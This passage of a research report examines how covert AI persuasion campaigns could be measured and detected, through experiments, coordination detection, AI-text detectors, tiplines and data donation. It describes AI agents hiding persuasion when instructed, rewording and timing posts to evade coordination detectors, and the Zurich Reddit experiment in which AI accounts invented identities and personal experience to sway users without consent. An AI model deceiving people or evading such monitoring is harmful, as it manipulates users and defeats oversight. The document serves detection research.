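A study that encourages people to avoid a campaign would still need a very large sample. Suppose researchers paid a random half of their participants to silence messages from unknown senders. Even if this stopped every conversation, the difference between the groups would be the same 0.23 points, so the study would again need 92,000 people per group. If the payments stopped only half the conversations, the study would need four times as many people.

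Encouraging people to reply would give the experiment far more statistical power. If a small payment raised the share who conversed from 2% to 50% among people who had already received the first text, the expected difference would be about six points, and around 130 people per group would be enough to detect it. But this would measure how persuadable people are when paid to reply. It would also send voters into a campaign's conversations for research, which is hard to justify if the campaign is deceptive.

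An experiment in Brazil shows that researchers can change what people see in a private channel without help from the company that runs it. For *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 700 WhatsApp users before the 2022 presidential election. They randomly assigned some of them to turn off automatic downloads of images, video and audio for three weeks. These users could still open a file by tapping on it, but the researchers asked them not to and monitored compliance. The experiment targeted media files because false rumours on WhatsApp spread mainly through them rather than through text. Participants answered a survey a few days after the election.

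Participants who had switched off downloads remembered fewer of the widely circulated false rumours, by 0.38 standard deviations. They also remembered fewer true news stories, but this reduction was smaller. On average, their accuracy in judging the rumours, their political polarization and their well-being did not detectably change. However, those who normally received political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who rarely received it became worse.

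The experiment found no average effect on polarization, but it could have missed one as small as the Wisconsin estimate. With 700 people split evenly, an experiment can reliably detect differences of about 0.21 standard deviations or more, which is nearly four points on the scale used here and about 16 times the Wisconsin average. The method would also need adapting for AI conversations, because they are mostly text and would continue with downloads switched off. Silencing unknown senders would come closer to stopping them, but it would also block doctors' offices and delivery drivers. Ventura and colleagues found that even their narrower change reduced how much real news people remembered.

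A before-and-after panel requires no intervention. Researchers interview the same people before and after a campaign, and compare the change among those it contacted with the change among the rest. The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the campaign, which is unlikely if the campaign targets undecided voters. Undecided voters tend to make up their minds as an election approaches, whether or not anyone texts them. They may also be getting more calls and advertisements from both sides.

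The panel would also contain very few conversations. Among 1,000 panel members whom the Wisconsin campaign had texted, only about 9 to 18 would have had a conversation with the agent. Even if these people were otherwise identical to the rest, researchers could reliably detect an effect only if it were at least 12 to 17 points. A panel is better suited to finding out how many people a campaign contacted than to estimating its effect on their opinions.

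### Whether AI's influence on elections is overestimated

Simon and Altay reviewed the 2024 elections, in which the large effects many people had predicted from generative AI did not appear. They argue that this is mainly because voters have limited attention, and a message has no effect unless somebody notices it. A persuasive message competes with entertainment, news and other campaigns. One woman in Cleveland told NPR that she received up to five political messages a day, and the cofounder of a Democratic technology group said that political texting worked until campaigns overused it.

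Other evidence comes from older forms of campaigning. An analysis of 40 field experiments in American general elections estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on people's choice of candidate. When researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce at scale.

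One part of this case is out of date. Simon and Altay relied on the 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, but newer models did better than the advertisements in the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues. The argument about attention doesn't depend on this comparison. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that some content reaches hundreds of times more people than typical content, while hardly any message is hundreds of times more persuasive than average. The share of people who converse is therefore the main factor to track in the formula.

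One reply is that small effects can decide close races. Chen and colleagues assume that a conversation wins over about 5% of the people who have it, which is the effect that remained after about a month in their first experiment. At that rate, the Wisconsin texts would have gained roughly 500 to 1,100 supporters. That wouldn't have changed the result, because Taylor won easily, but George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. An effect large enough to decide such an election could be far too small for any realistic survey to detect. But it would matter only if the rival campaign wasn't gaining as many supporters by similar means.

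A second reply is that repeated contact could have a larger effect than a single conversation, but the evidence on this is thin. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with short partisan articles and videos. In the first, which began with 7,393 people, some participants read an article about legalizing marijuana in each of two survey waves a week apart. The effect of one article or video could last about a week, but the paper concludes that testing whether a second adds to the first would take an unrealistic number of people. Earlier studies it reviews found that a second exposure added less than the first, or nothing. Simon and Altay also cite the large advertising experiment, in which 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 advertisements each, with minimal impact. None of these studies tested repeated conversations, in which an AI could respond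 to doubts left over from the previous one.

The third reply is that AI keeps making persuasion cheaper. Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. The comparison favours chatbots because it counts their full effect from the survey experiments but only 1% of advertising's, the lowest of the experts' estimates. With the median estimate of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The Wisconsin texts, at $4 to $8 per conversation, would have cost about $80 to $160 per persuaded voter if each conversation had the same 5-point effect.

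Cheaper AI models would barely change these figures. In the Meta test without payments, a conversation cost $3.68, and only about five cents of that was for running the model. Almost all the money was spent getting someone to start talking. AI saves far more when the alternative is paying people to write the replies.

At present reply rates, the sceptics therefore have the stronger case on campaigns that send unsolicited texts. Their case is weaker for general-purpose chatbots, where users start the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to these chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. If a company slanted its chatbot's answers on an issue, the slanted answers would reach everyone who asked about it, with no need to get them to reply to a text first. An average shift of one point among these users would be about four times the estimated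 average shift among everyone texted in Wisconsin.

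## Whether a tailored AI message can be recognized when seen

Researchers must identify a campaign's conversations before they can count them or estimate their effect. One way is to compare messages sent to different people, since those from one campaign should have something in common even when no two share a sentence. This can work when researchers have many messages and the campaign pushes its point often. The other way is to look for signs within a single conversation, but both people and software miss most of them.

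### How coordination detection works

On public social media, researchers look for campaigns mainly by comparing accounts, on the assumption that people who act independently rarely behave alike. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 125 papers on the subject, a literature that grew quickly after Facebook began to publicize "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in 2018. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), for example, linked Twitter accounts that shared the same links, hashtags or text, reposted the same tweets, or reposted tweets unusually fast.

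A program scores each pair of accounts by how often they do the same thing, connects the pairs with high scores, and looks for tightly connected groups. *Setting the clock* (2026) explains that many methods count two similar actions as coordinated only if they fall within the same time window. A short window misses campaigns that spread out their posts, while a long one connects people who merely reacted to the same news.

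Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested how well these signals hold up when an AI writes every message afresh. They took real messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered conflicts in the Middle East, and added fictional campaigns of 5 to 20 channels written by AI. (They added them only to their own copy of the data.) This let them know exactly which channels belonged to a campaign, which researchers almost never know about real ones. For most signals, they measured the connection between two channels as

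strength = matching pairs of posts ÷ √(posts by channel 1 × posts by channel 2)

Without the division, large news channels that cover the same events would look the most suspicious. Ten matches give a strength of 0.1 between two channels with 100 posts each, but only 0.01 between two channels with 1,000 posts each.

| Signal | Campaign that makes no effort to hide it | Campaign that does |
|---|---|---|
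| Same text within an hour | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 (AI rewords each post) |
| Same link within an hour | 1.00 | No information (posts carry no link) |
| Posting at the same moments | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 (posts spread over six hours) |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 | 0.74–0.80 (vague claims without distinctive names) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 (vague claims, one a day instead of four) |

*Chance that the detector gives a campaign channel a higher score than an ordinary one. 0.5 is guessing. In the "similar wording" row, both campaigns reword their posts.*

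A campaign loses nothing when the first three signals disappear. Similarity of meaning is the signal most likely to remain. To measure it, researchers use a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers even if one is in English and the other in Russian.

But 0.87 is less useful than it looks. When campaign channels posted their message once a day among ten ordinary posts, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of campaign channels also flagged 17% of ordinary ones. These false positives included 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones. Ordinary channels that relay the same news agencies or repeat each other look much like a campaign.

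### Comparing private conversations

These Telegram channels broadcast to the public, and most of the signals would probably be weaker in private conversations. An agent that answers texts mostly writes when the voter does, and its wording depends on what the voter asked. Links may still be a useful signal, because a campaign that wants donations has to send people somewhere to give. The argument should still be present too, but an account that chats for weeks about football before mentioning an election would mix it with far more small talk than the quiet Telegram campaigns did.

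Researchers also need at least two conversations from the same campaign to compare. If one conversation in 1,000 belongs to a campaign and researchers collect 1,000 at random, they have only a 26% chance of getting two or more from it. With 5,000 the chance is 96%, but they would still have to find about five related conversations among thousands of unrelated ones. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) recommends that platforms continuously scan live traffic for unlikely patterns of coordination. A service with access to message content could do this, but an end-to-end encrypted messaging app could not.

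### Customers who did not notice the steering

The person talking to an AI has the best view of the conversation, but may still not notice what the AI is doing. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading models. The software had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random and marked them as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better than the rest on average.

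| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

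After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. In the covert condition, the difficulty was noticing the bias at all, which only 14.6% did. Of the books those people named, 68% were sponsored.

Even the 14.6% may overstate how many people would detect covert persuasion. The published scores imply that about 10–12% of people reported bias when the search page or assistant only placed the sponsored books first, so covert persuasion raised that share by only a few percentage points. The question also suggested to participants that something might be wrong, a hint ordinary shoppers don't get. But participants had only one short session and little at stake, and people who use the same assistant for months might learn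 to recognize its patterns.

The assistant left evidence in its descriptions. When told to persuade, it wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others, and it often attached warnings to the books it wanted people to skip. When it was also told to hide this, the difference fell to 29 words. A customer who sees a handful of books can easily mistake the extra detail for honest enthusiasm. A researcher who had thousands of sessions, and who knew or guessed who the sponsor was, could see that the enthusiasm went to the sponsored books.

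### Four months of AI comments on Reddit

Participants in the shopping study could report the bias afterwards. An experiment on Reddit is closer to a real campaign, because the people who talked to the AI didn't know there was an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts in r/changemyview, a forum of nearly four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

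*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' abstract, describes how AI models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post and another model picked one through a knockout tournament. For some posts, an AI first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past comments. Software then waited at least ten minutes before publishing the reply, which avoided an instant response that might have exposed the accounts.

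The AI comments earned deltas 9–18% of the time, depending on the version, compared with 3% for human comments. Replies that used the guessed profile did about as well as generic ones (18% and 17%). The AI rates are based on 478 posts. The researchers had replied to 1,061, but they excluded more than half because those posts were later deleted. The human rate comes from ordinary comments on the forum, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized one.

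The archive that Reddit let the moderators release contains 1,532 comments, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used an AI model to label each comment in the archive. In 43% of comments, the AI that wrote them claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a traumatic past. It appealed to personal experience in 65%, although it had none, and to outside sources such as studies or laws in 75%. It disagreed with the poster in nearly all the comments, but also conceded something in 73%.

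Earlier studies of human comments on the forum had found far fewer appeals to authority, and Jaidka and Ahmed treat the difference as a signature of the AI accounts. They did not compare the AI's comments with human comments in the same threads, so some of the difference may come from the topics. The signature would also have been hard to see at the time, because the 1,532 AI comments were spread over 1,515 threads and a reader of any one thread would usually have seen only one.

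The experiment became known because the researchers disclosed it in a message to the moderators in March 2025, after collecting their data. The moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit's chief lawyer said the company had not known about it either, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The moderators objected that nobody had consented, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

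The researchers say users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments, but some users may have suspected it and kept quiet because of the forum's Rule 3. When the moderators announced the experiment in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they had to clarify that the rule did not stop users from discussing the fake accounts in that thread. Reddit had also removed about 20 of the 34 accounts for breaking its terms of service, but it had not identified the campaign they belonged to.

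### Telling an AI from a person

People do somewhat better when they know their partner may be a machine. *Who are you?* (2026) summarizes a game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or an AI. They identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when that partner was an AI.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge talked to a person and an AI at the same time and had to pick the human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular kind of person, and much less often without them. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges' final decisions were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16, and undecided in three, although the Finnish researchers had expected their language and culture to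 trip up the AI.

These judges could ask trick questions, and most knew that a machine was likely to be there. A voter who gets a friendly text has no such warning, and a researcher who reads the conversation later can't ask questions. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports that people who only read a text are 50–52% accurate, which is little better than guessing.

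AI may still be easier to recognize in phone calls. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified 73% of spoken dialogues correctly. Nine AI models did worse on the same task, averaging 45%, and the best of them reached 63%.

### Software that looks for AI text

Many AI-text detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. One word is weak evidence, so the detector averages over many. If words were independent, the noise in that average would shrink with the square root of the number of words. A 25-word text message has about a ninth as many words as a typical AI comment in the Reddit experiment, so its score would be about three times as noisy. Pooling all the agent's messages in a conversation would remove some of this noise, but a conversation that ends after two replies has little text to pool.

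Length can also be a clue. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) notes that AI text tends to be longer than human text, and the comments it classified as AI-assisted were longer. A texting agent that keeps its replies short removes this clue. The study also shows how a detector can fail to measure how common AI text is. It classified comments as AI-assisted if they fell below the 30th percentile of a "human probability" score. If that percentile refers to the comments in the sample, about 30% of them would get the label whether AI had helped with half of them or none.

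Detectors do much better when they can train on text from the model they are trying to detect. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had one open-weight model imitate 100 of the Telegram channels they studied. A simple program that looked at short strings of letters gave the imitation a more AI-like score than the real post in 96% of comparisons, but it had trained on thousands of posts by the same model. Investigators who face an unknown campaign don't know which model it uses or what instructions the model was given, and people may have edited or translated the text. For this reason, *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) looks for coordination across platforms and avoids what it calls "brittle direct AI authorship claims".

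### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a much better detector flagged 90% of campaign conversations (a sensitivity of 90%) and only 1% of all others (a specificity of 99%). Suppose also that one conversation in 1,000 belonged to a campaign. Among 100,000 conversations, the detector would flag 90 of the 100 campaign conversations and 999 of the 99,900 others. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, would be correct.

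| Share of conversations in a campaign | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

*Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99%.*

At a prevalence of one in 1,000, specificity would have to be about 99.9% for half the flags to be correct, and human judgement falls far short of that. If players in the 1.5-million-person game mistook about a quarter of humans for machines, which would roughly fit their overall score, only about one accusation in 400 would be correct at the same prevalence.

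A second detector could help a great deal. If it were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, 89% of the conversations that both flagged would belong to the campaign. Independence is hard to get, though, because two detectors that react to smooth, well-organized prose will wrongly flag the same careful writers.

Researchers who only want to know how common campaign conversations are don't need every flag to be right, because they can subtract the expected false alarms:

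estimated share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is correct. But a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the true rate were 1.1% and the researchers assumed 1%, they would estimate about twice as many campaign conversations as there are. If it were 0.9%, their estimate would be below zero.

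### AI-written, persuasive, or part of a campaign

A flag can also correctly identify a message as AI-written without showing that someone wants it to persuade or that it belongs to a campaign. These are three separate judgements, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

AI authorship is the weakest sign of a campaign, because people use AI for all sorts of messages. Suppose AI wrote one side of one in ten conversations, and one in 1,000 was part of a campaign. Even a flawless AI-text detector would then flag 100 conversations for every one from the campaign. It would also miss campaigns that rely on human writers. When the AI identifies itself as AI, as the Wisconsin agent did, the recipient learns nothing from the detector.

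Persuasion is harder to define. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained small programs called probes to read a language model's internal activity as it processed a conversation. The probes could often identify the point at which someone agreed or refused to give to charity, but in one conversation a probe misclassified a friendly "Have a nice day!" after a refusal as a sign that the persuasion had worked. When GPT-4 and a human labelled the kind of appeal the persuader was making, their agreement was only 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on labels this inconsistent can't reliably identify the kind of appeal.

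Even a perfect persuasion detector could not have picked out the AI's comments on r/changemyview, because everyone there is supposed to persuade. In the shopping study, by contrast, customers knew that an AI was recommending books to them, but not that it had instructions to favour particular ones.

Similarity across recipients is better evidence of a campaign, but it can also have innocent causes. Mannocci and colleagues point out that protesters and boycotters also coordinate online, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that sudden waves of genuine grassroots activity are hard to tell from malicious ones. A successful campaign makes the distinction harder, because the people it persuades start to repeat its arguments. In a simulation by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, some of the ordinary channels that a detector wrongly flagged had picked up the campaign's story from campaign channels.

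Widespread use of AI may also make unrelated people sound alike. When one model wrote for all the ordinary channels in that simulation, their posts were about 40 times as similar in meaning as those of the real channels, by the detector's measure. A campaign the detector had found perfectly among real posts then became almost impossible to find. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real information campaigns without direct human control. Two strangers whose assistants run on the same model could therefore send near-identical arguments for a candidate without anyone organizing them. To show that a campaign was behind the messages, an investigator would need evidence about the senders, such as a common client, shared instructions to the AI, or one phone number texting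 thousands of strangers an hour.

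## Tiplines

Researchers can compare private conversations only if someone shares them, and the simplest way to get them is to ask. A tipline is a number or account to which people forward messages they want checked or reported. Because these people already have the messages on their phones, a tipline works without the messaging service's help and without breaking encryption. Fact-checkers have run tiplines on WhatsApp in Brazil since 2018 and in India since 2019, mostly to find rumours that reach many people in the same form. Messages in an individualized campaign vary from person to person, so there is little such repetition to find.

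### From forwarded message to answer

A fact-checking organization sets up an account and advertises its number. Suppose a voter forwards it a message claiming that a politician faked a leg injury. Software compares the text with earlier tips by meaning, as researchers did with the Telegram posts. For a picture, it computes a short fingerprint that barely changes if somebody saves the file in another format. If a checker has already checked the claim, the voter gets the answer at once. If not, the software adds the message to a group of similar ones or starts a new group, and a person has to research the claim. When the checker publishes a verdict, the tipline sends it to the people who asked.

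Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, examined 580 text tips from 451 users. Checkers took about three days on average to deal with a new claim, and finished about 94% within four days. Roughly two-thirds of the tips got no verdict on whether they were true, usually because they were out of scope, such as a question about the capital of India, or gave too little information, such as a message saying only that somebody should talk to the sender because the matter was serious.

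### India's 2019 election

The main evaluation of a tipline is *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022). It covers a tipline that ran for four months around India's 2019 general election and received 88,662 text messages and 48,978 images. To see what the tipline had missed, Kazemi and colleagues compared these tips with messages from over 5,000 public WhatsApp groups that discussed politics. Anyone with the link can join such a group, so researchers can count how often an item appears there, which they can't do for private chats.

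The tipline received 67% of the images and 23% of the text messages shared more than 100 times in the public groups. It still covered texts better than published fact-checks, which matched only 12 of 119 popular texts.

The tipline also tended to receive the most widely shared images before the public groups did. About half of the images found in both places reached the public groups first, but about 80% of the most-shared tenth reached the tipline first. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that these images had already been passing between individuals and small private groups. For items found in both places, 39% of image shares and 32% of text shares in the public groups came after the first tip, so a fast enough fact-checker could have had an answer ready before much of the sharing.

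An individualized campaign consists mainly of text, so 23% is the more relevant figure, and even that depended on repetition. In the groups of texts that contained a checkable claim, about three-quarters of the submissions were exact copies of another submission. The software could also match texts despite some rewording. Its largest election-related group contained 213 versions, in five languages, of the same false advice to voters missing from the electoral roll. But an AI agent that discusses abortion with one voter and crime with the next might not make the same claim to both.

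In *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil*, Burgos describes a tipline that 24 newsrooms ran in Brazil during the 2018 presidential election. It received 105,078 messages in 12 weeks, including 541 identical copies of one text. The analysis concentrated on the most repeated items and largely left out the many rare ones, which would have included any conversations from an individualized campaign.

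### Tiplines today

These results predate AI agents that could hold persuasive conversations at scale, and tiplines have since grown. *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (Hale, Belisario and colleagues, 2024) reports that three fact-checkers received 49,422 submissions from 14,959 users during the election. Another 223,621 came through a WhatsApp chatbot run by the country's election authority. People forwarded long messages to the fact-checkers but typed short questions into the chatbot, as if using a search engine. A checker may learn from a typed question what worried someone, but not the wording of the message that caused the worry.

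Meedan's *Check*, a page about the software behind many tiplines, reports that the software powered 58 tiplines in 2025, with 143,631 users in 34 languages and dialects. The average was about 2,500 users per tipline. The software also works on Messenger, Telegram, LINE and Viber.

The organizations that answer the tips are under financial strain. Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* counted nearly 440 fact-checking projects worldwide, about 4% fewer than a year earlier. Many WhatsApp tiplines belong to partners in the fact-checking program of Meta, WhatsApp's owner. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end that program in the United States (Meedan, *Meta divests from information integrity*).

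Some tiplines now specialize in AI-made media. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit opened one on WhatsApp in March 2024, shortly before voting began in the national election (World Economic Forum, 2024). People send it audio and video they suspect is wholly or partly AI-generated. According to *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026), AI-made content accounted for about 20% of the 1,067 fact-checks that the Indian organization BOOM published in 2025, at least double the previous share. As with older rumours, many people usually receive the same fake video, so matching can still find it.

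Phone companies run a simpler kind of tipline for spam. In Britain, people can forward a suspicious text to 7726 for free, and their network can investigate the sender and block the number. Ofcom, the communications regulator, estimated in *New rules to protect people and businesses against mobile messaging scams* (2025) that the service received 100 million reports in the year to April 2025. Ofcom's *What to do about a scam call, text or message* (2026) explains that people usually can't forward messages from WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal to 7726 and have to report them inside the app. If a campaign uses both text messages and WhatsApp, the reports about it will go to different companies.

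### Twenty-one tips

Suppose an AI agent holds 21,000 persuasive conversations, about as many as the higher count from Wisconsin, and one person in 1,000 reports theirs. The tipline receives 21 tips, each worded differently, among thousands about other things.

The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the real rate could be much higher or lower. In India, a text shared 100 times in public groups had roughly a 23% chance of reaching the tipline. If every share was equally likely to prompt a tip, the chance was about 1 in 400 per share. The chance per reader was much lower, because each share went to a whole group. British phone users report far more often when they recognize a text as suspicious. About 8% of those who had received one in the previous three months had reported to a special number.

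The method used in India would probably have missed the 21 tips. The software sorted 37,823 different texts into 20,856 groups, but a journalist reviewed only the 559 groups that contained five or more different messages. If the 21 tips matched nothing, they would have been among the roughly 20,300 groups that nobody read.

The sender's phone number could connect the tips much better than the wording could. If the campaign spread its conversations evenly over 100 numbers, there would be a 90% chance that at least two of the 21 tips involved the same number. With 1,000 numbers, the chance would be only 19%. Kazemi and colleagues could not have made this comparison, because their data included each tip's content and time and an anonymous code for the person who submitted it, but not the number the message came from.

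A link can connect tips in the same way if the campaign sends one. Ofcom's *New rules to thwart text message scammers and protect consumers and businesses* (2026) require British phone companies to collect reported numbers and links, and to block messages that contain malicious ones. However, Kazemi and colleagues found links very hard to group, partly because senders use shortening services that give the same page many addresses.

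Tips may also share an approach or a request. ISPreview's *O2 UK warns of new scam texts* (2025) gives two examples of what the network O2 calls the "Hi Mum/Hi Dad" scam: "Hey mum save my new number" and "Hi Dad, did you get this?" The messages share almost no words, but in both the sender poses as the recipient's child. A shared request to vote for a candidate is weaker evidence of a link between tips, since genuine supporters make it too.

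The pattern of the conversation might be more distinctive. For example, several strangers could each have started with an apparent wrong number, chatted about family for two weeks and then asked about the election. An investigator could summarize each conversation as a sequence of steps and compare the sequences. This requires the whole conversation, but most tipline users forward a single message.

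A tipline can find a campaign much more easily if the campaign opens with a standard text. If one in 1,000 of the more than 1.1 million people texted in Wisconsin had forwarded the opening message, a tipline would have received over 1,100 tips with much the same wording. It would have found the campaign even if nobody who had talked to the agent reported it. A covert campaign could avoid this by having the AI write a different opening for each person.

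### A form for conversations

A tipline for individualized campaigns should ask for the whole conversation rather than a single message, along with the sender's number or account name, the date of first contact, and any links. People could add who started the conversation, what the other side seemed to want, and whether it said it was an AI or named an organization. It would help to ask how they heard about the tipline, since publicity can increase reports even when campaigning hasn't increased. The tipline should ask separately for permission to use the conversation in research, so that people can get help without agreeing to that.

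Every extra question on a tipline form will put some people off. In Ofcom's 2024 survey *Experiences of suspicious calls, texts and app messages*, 22% of people who hadn't reported a suspicious message or call said that doing so would take too long. A sensible form would take the screenshots first, let software extract the phone number and dates, and make the other questions optional. It would also ask people to keep the conversation until someone has looked at it. Ofcom usually advises people to report a suspicious text and then delete it, which is reasonable for a scam but destroys evidence a researcher might need later.

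People also need a reason to send messages to a tipline. Kazemi and colleagues knew of no successful tipline run purely for research, and found that users often wrote again if they hadn't received an answer. A tipline may be unable to give a true-or-false verdict on a persuasive conversation. The journalist in the Indian study used a definition of checkable claims that excluded personal experience, and the AI accounts on r/changemyview invented personal experience in most of their comments. It might be more useful to tell users that nine other people have reported the same phone number.

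A rival could also submit conversations that never happened. Kazemi and colleagues warn that malicious users could poison a tipline's data, and suggest limiting requests per user. That limit would help less against someone with many accounts and an AI that can write many different fake transcripts. Investigators should look for independent evidence, such as a phone company's record of the number, before accusing anyone.

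### Who reports, and who doesn't

The people who report a campaign are not a random sample of those it contacts. They have to know the tipline exists, suspect something is wrong, and trust its operator enough to send a private conversation.

Awareness is low even for a national service. Ofcom surveyed 2,128 British adults and found that 76% of mobile users had never heard of 7726 or any similar number. Of those who had recently received a suspicious text, 25% reported it in some way, while 63% blocked the number. The most common reason for not reporting a message or call, given by 39%, was not knowing whom to tell. After learning about 7726, 46% of those who hadn't heard of it said they were very likely to use it next time. Publicity could therefore raise the number of reports several times over even if the number of suspicious texts stayed the same.

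A large number of reports can also come from few people. At most about 10% of mobile users in the survey had ever used 7726, which would be about 5.5 million adults. If that share was similar a year later, the 100 million reports would average about 18 per user that year. The total may include reports that people made with a button on their phone without knowing that the reports went to 7726. The total also doesn't measure how many people received suspicious texts.

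Tiplines rely on people becoming suspicious, which is a bigger problem for measuring persuasion than for measuring scams. Ofcom's reporting rates apply only to people who had already noticed something suspicious, and most customers in the shopping experiment did not notice covert steering. Someone who enjoys a conversation with a stranger, changes their mind and never wonders who was writing will not send a tip. A campaign that gets better at hiding its purpose can therefore reach more people while producing fewer tips.

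Trust affects which campaigns people report to a tipline. Most of the viral messages sent to the Brazilian tipline in 2018 supported Jair Bolsonaro. But the tipline did not receive many copies of one notorious rumour from his supporters, that his opponent had distributed erotic baby bottles to children. Burgos suggests that users may have found such stories too silly to check, or that the stories circulated mainly among people who didn't use the tipline, but the tips alone don't show which. In the Indian data from 2021, Shahi and Hale found no user with claims checked by more than one organization, which suggests that each tipline had its own audience. If supporters of one party distrust the organization that runs a tipline, it could miss a campaign aimed at them.

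Tips therefore can't give a campaign's reach. In simplified form,

tips = conversations × share who suspect something × share of those who report it

and a tipline observes only the left-hand side. Twenty-one tips could come from 2,100 conversations if one person in 100 reports, or from 210,000 if one in 10,000 does. Only some other count of the same campaign could narrow this down. An absence of tips is just as hard to interpret. If one person in 100,000 reports, a campaign with 21,000 conversations has an 81% chance of producing no tips at all.

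### Early warning and examples

A tipline can still reveal a campaign while it is running. In the Indian study, half of all submissions about a typical claim arrived within about five hours. Virgin Media O2, a British phone company, uses reports to 7726 to block fraudsters' numbers and identify new trends. People will report an account later if it spends weeks on small talk, since nobody has reason to report it until it brings up the election.

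Tiplines also give researchers the content of conversations that participants choose to share. Even one complete conversation shows what the agent argued, how it described itself and when it turned to politics. Researchers can then look for the same phone number, link or approach in other sources. Meedan's *Cryptochat* describes a project to build a legal and ethical framework for collecting such tips from users who opt in.

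## Data donation

In data donation, people export their own message or chatbot records and give them to researchers. These records can include conversations that nobody found suspicious, which tiplines miss. Researchers can also calculate the share of donors a campaign contacted, which they can't do with tipline reports alone. If 1,000 people donate and 20 of them had heard from a campaign, researchers know that the other 980 had not, at least in the records they gave. The method has worked well for WhatsApp groups and for ChatGPT, but researchers have collected far fewer one-to-one chats between people, which is where a covert agent would operate.

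### From export to upload

A donor first needs a copy of their records. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to the personal data that companies hold about them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) asked participants to use this right to obtain their ChatGPT histories. Some services also have an export button that works outside the EU. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used OpenAI's to collect histories in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

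Software then removes names and contact details. In the four-country study, a script did this on the donor's own machine before the upload. Some tools also let donors check what is left. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that let users of Character.AI, a site where people chat with AI characters, review their chats and black out sensitive passages before submitting them. Finally, the donor uploads the file, usually answers a short survey, and is paid.

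Removing contact details protects donors, but it also removes the phone numbers that could link conversations from the same campaign. The script could instead replace each number with the same code every time, so that two donors contacted from the same number would have matching codes. It would have to compute the codes with a secret key, because otherwise anyone could try every possible phone number until one produced a given code.

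### What people can export

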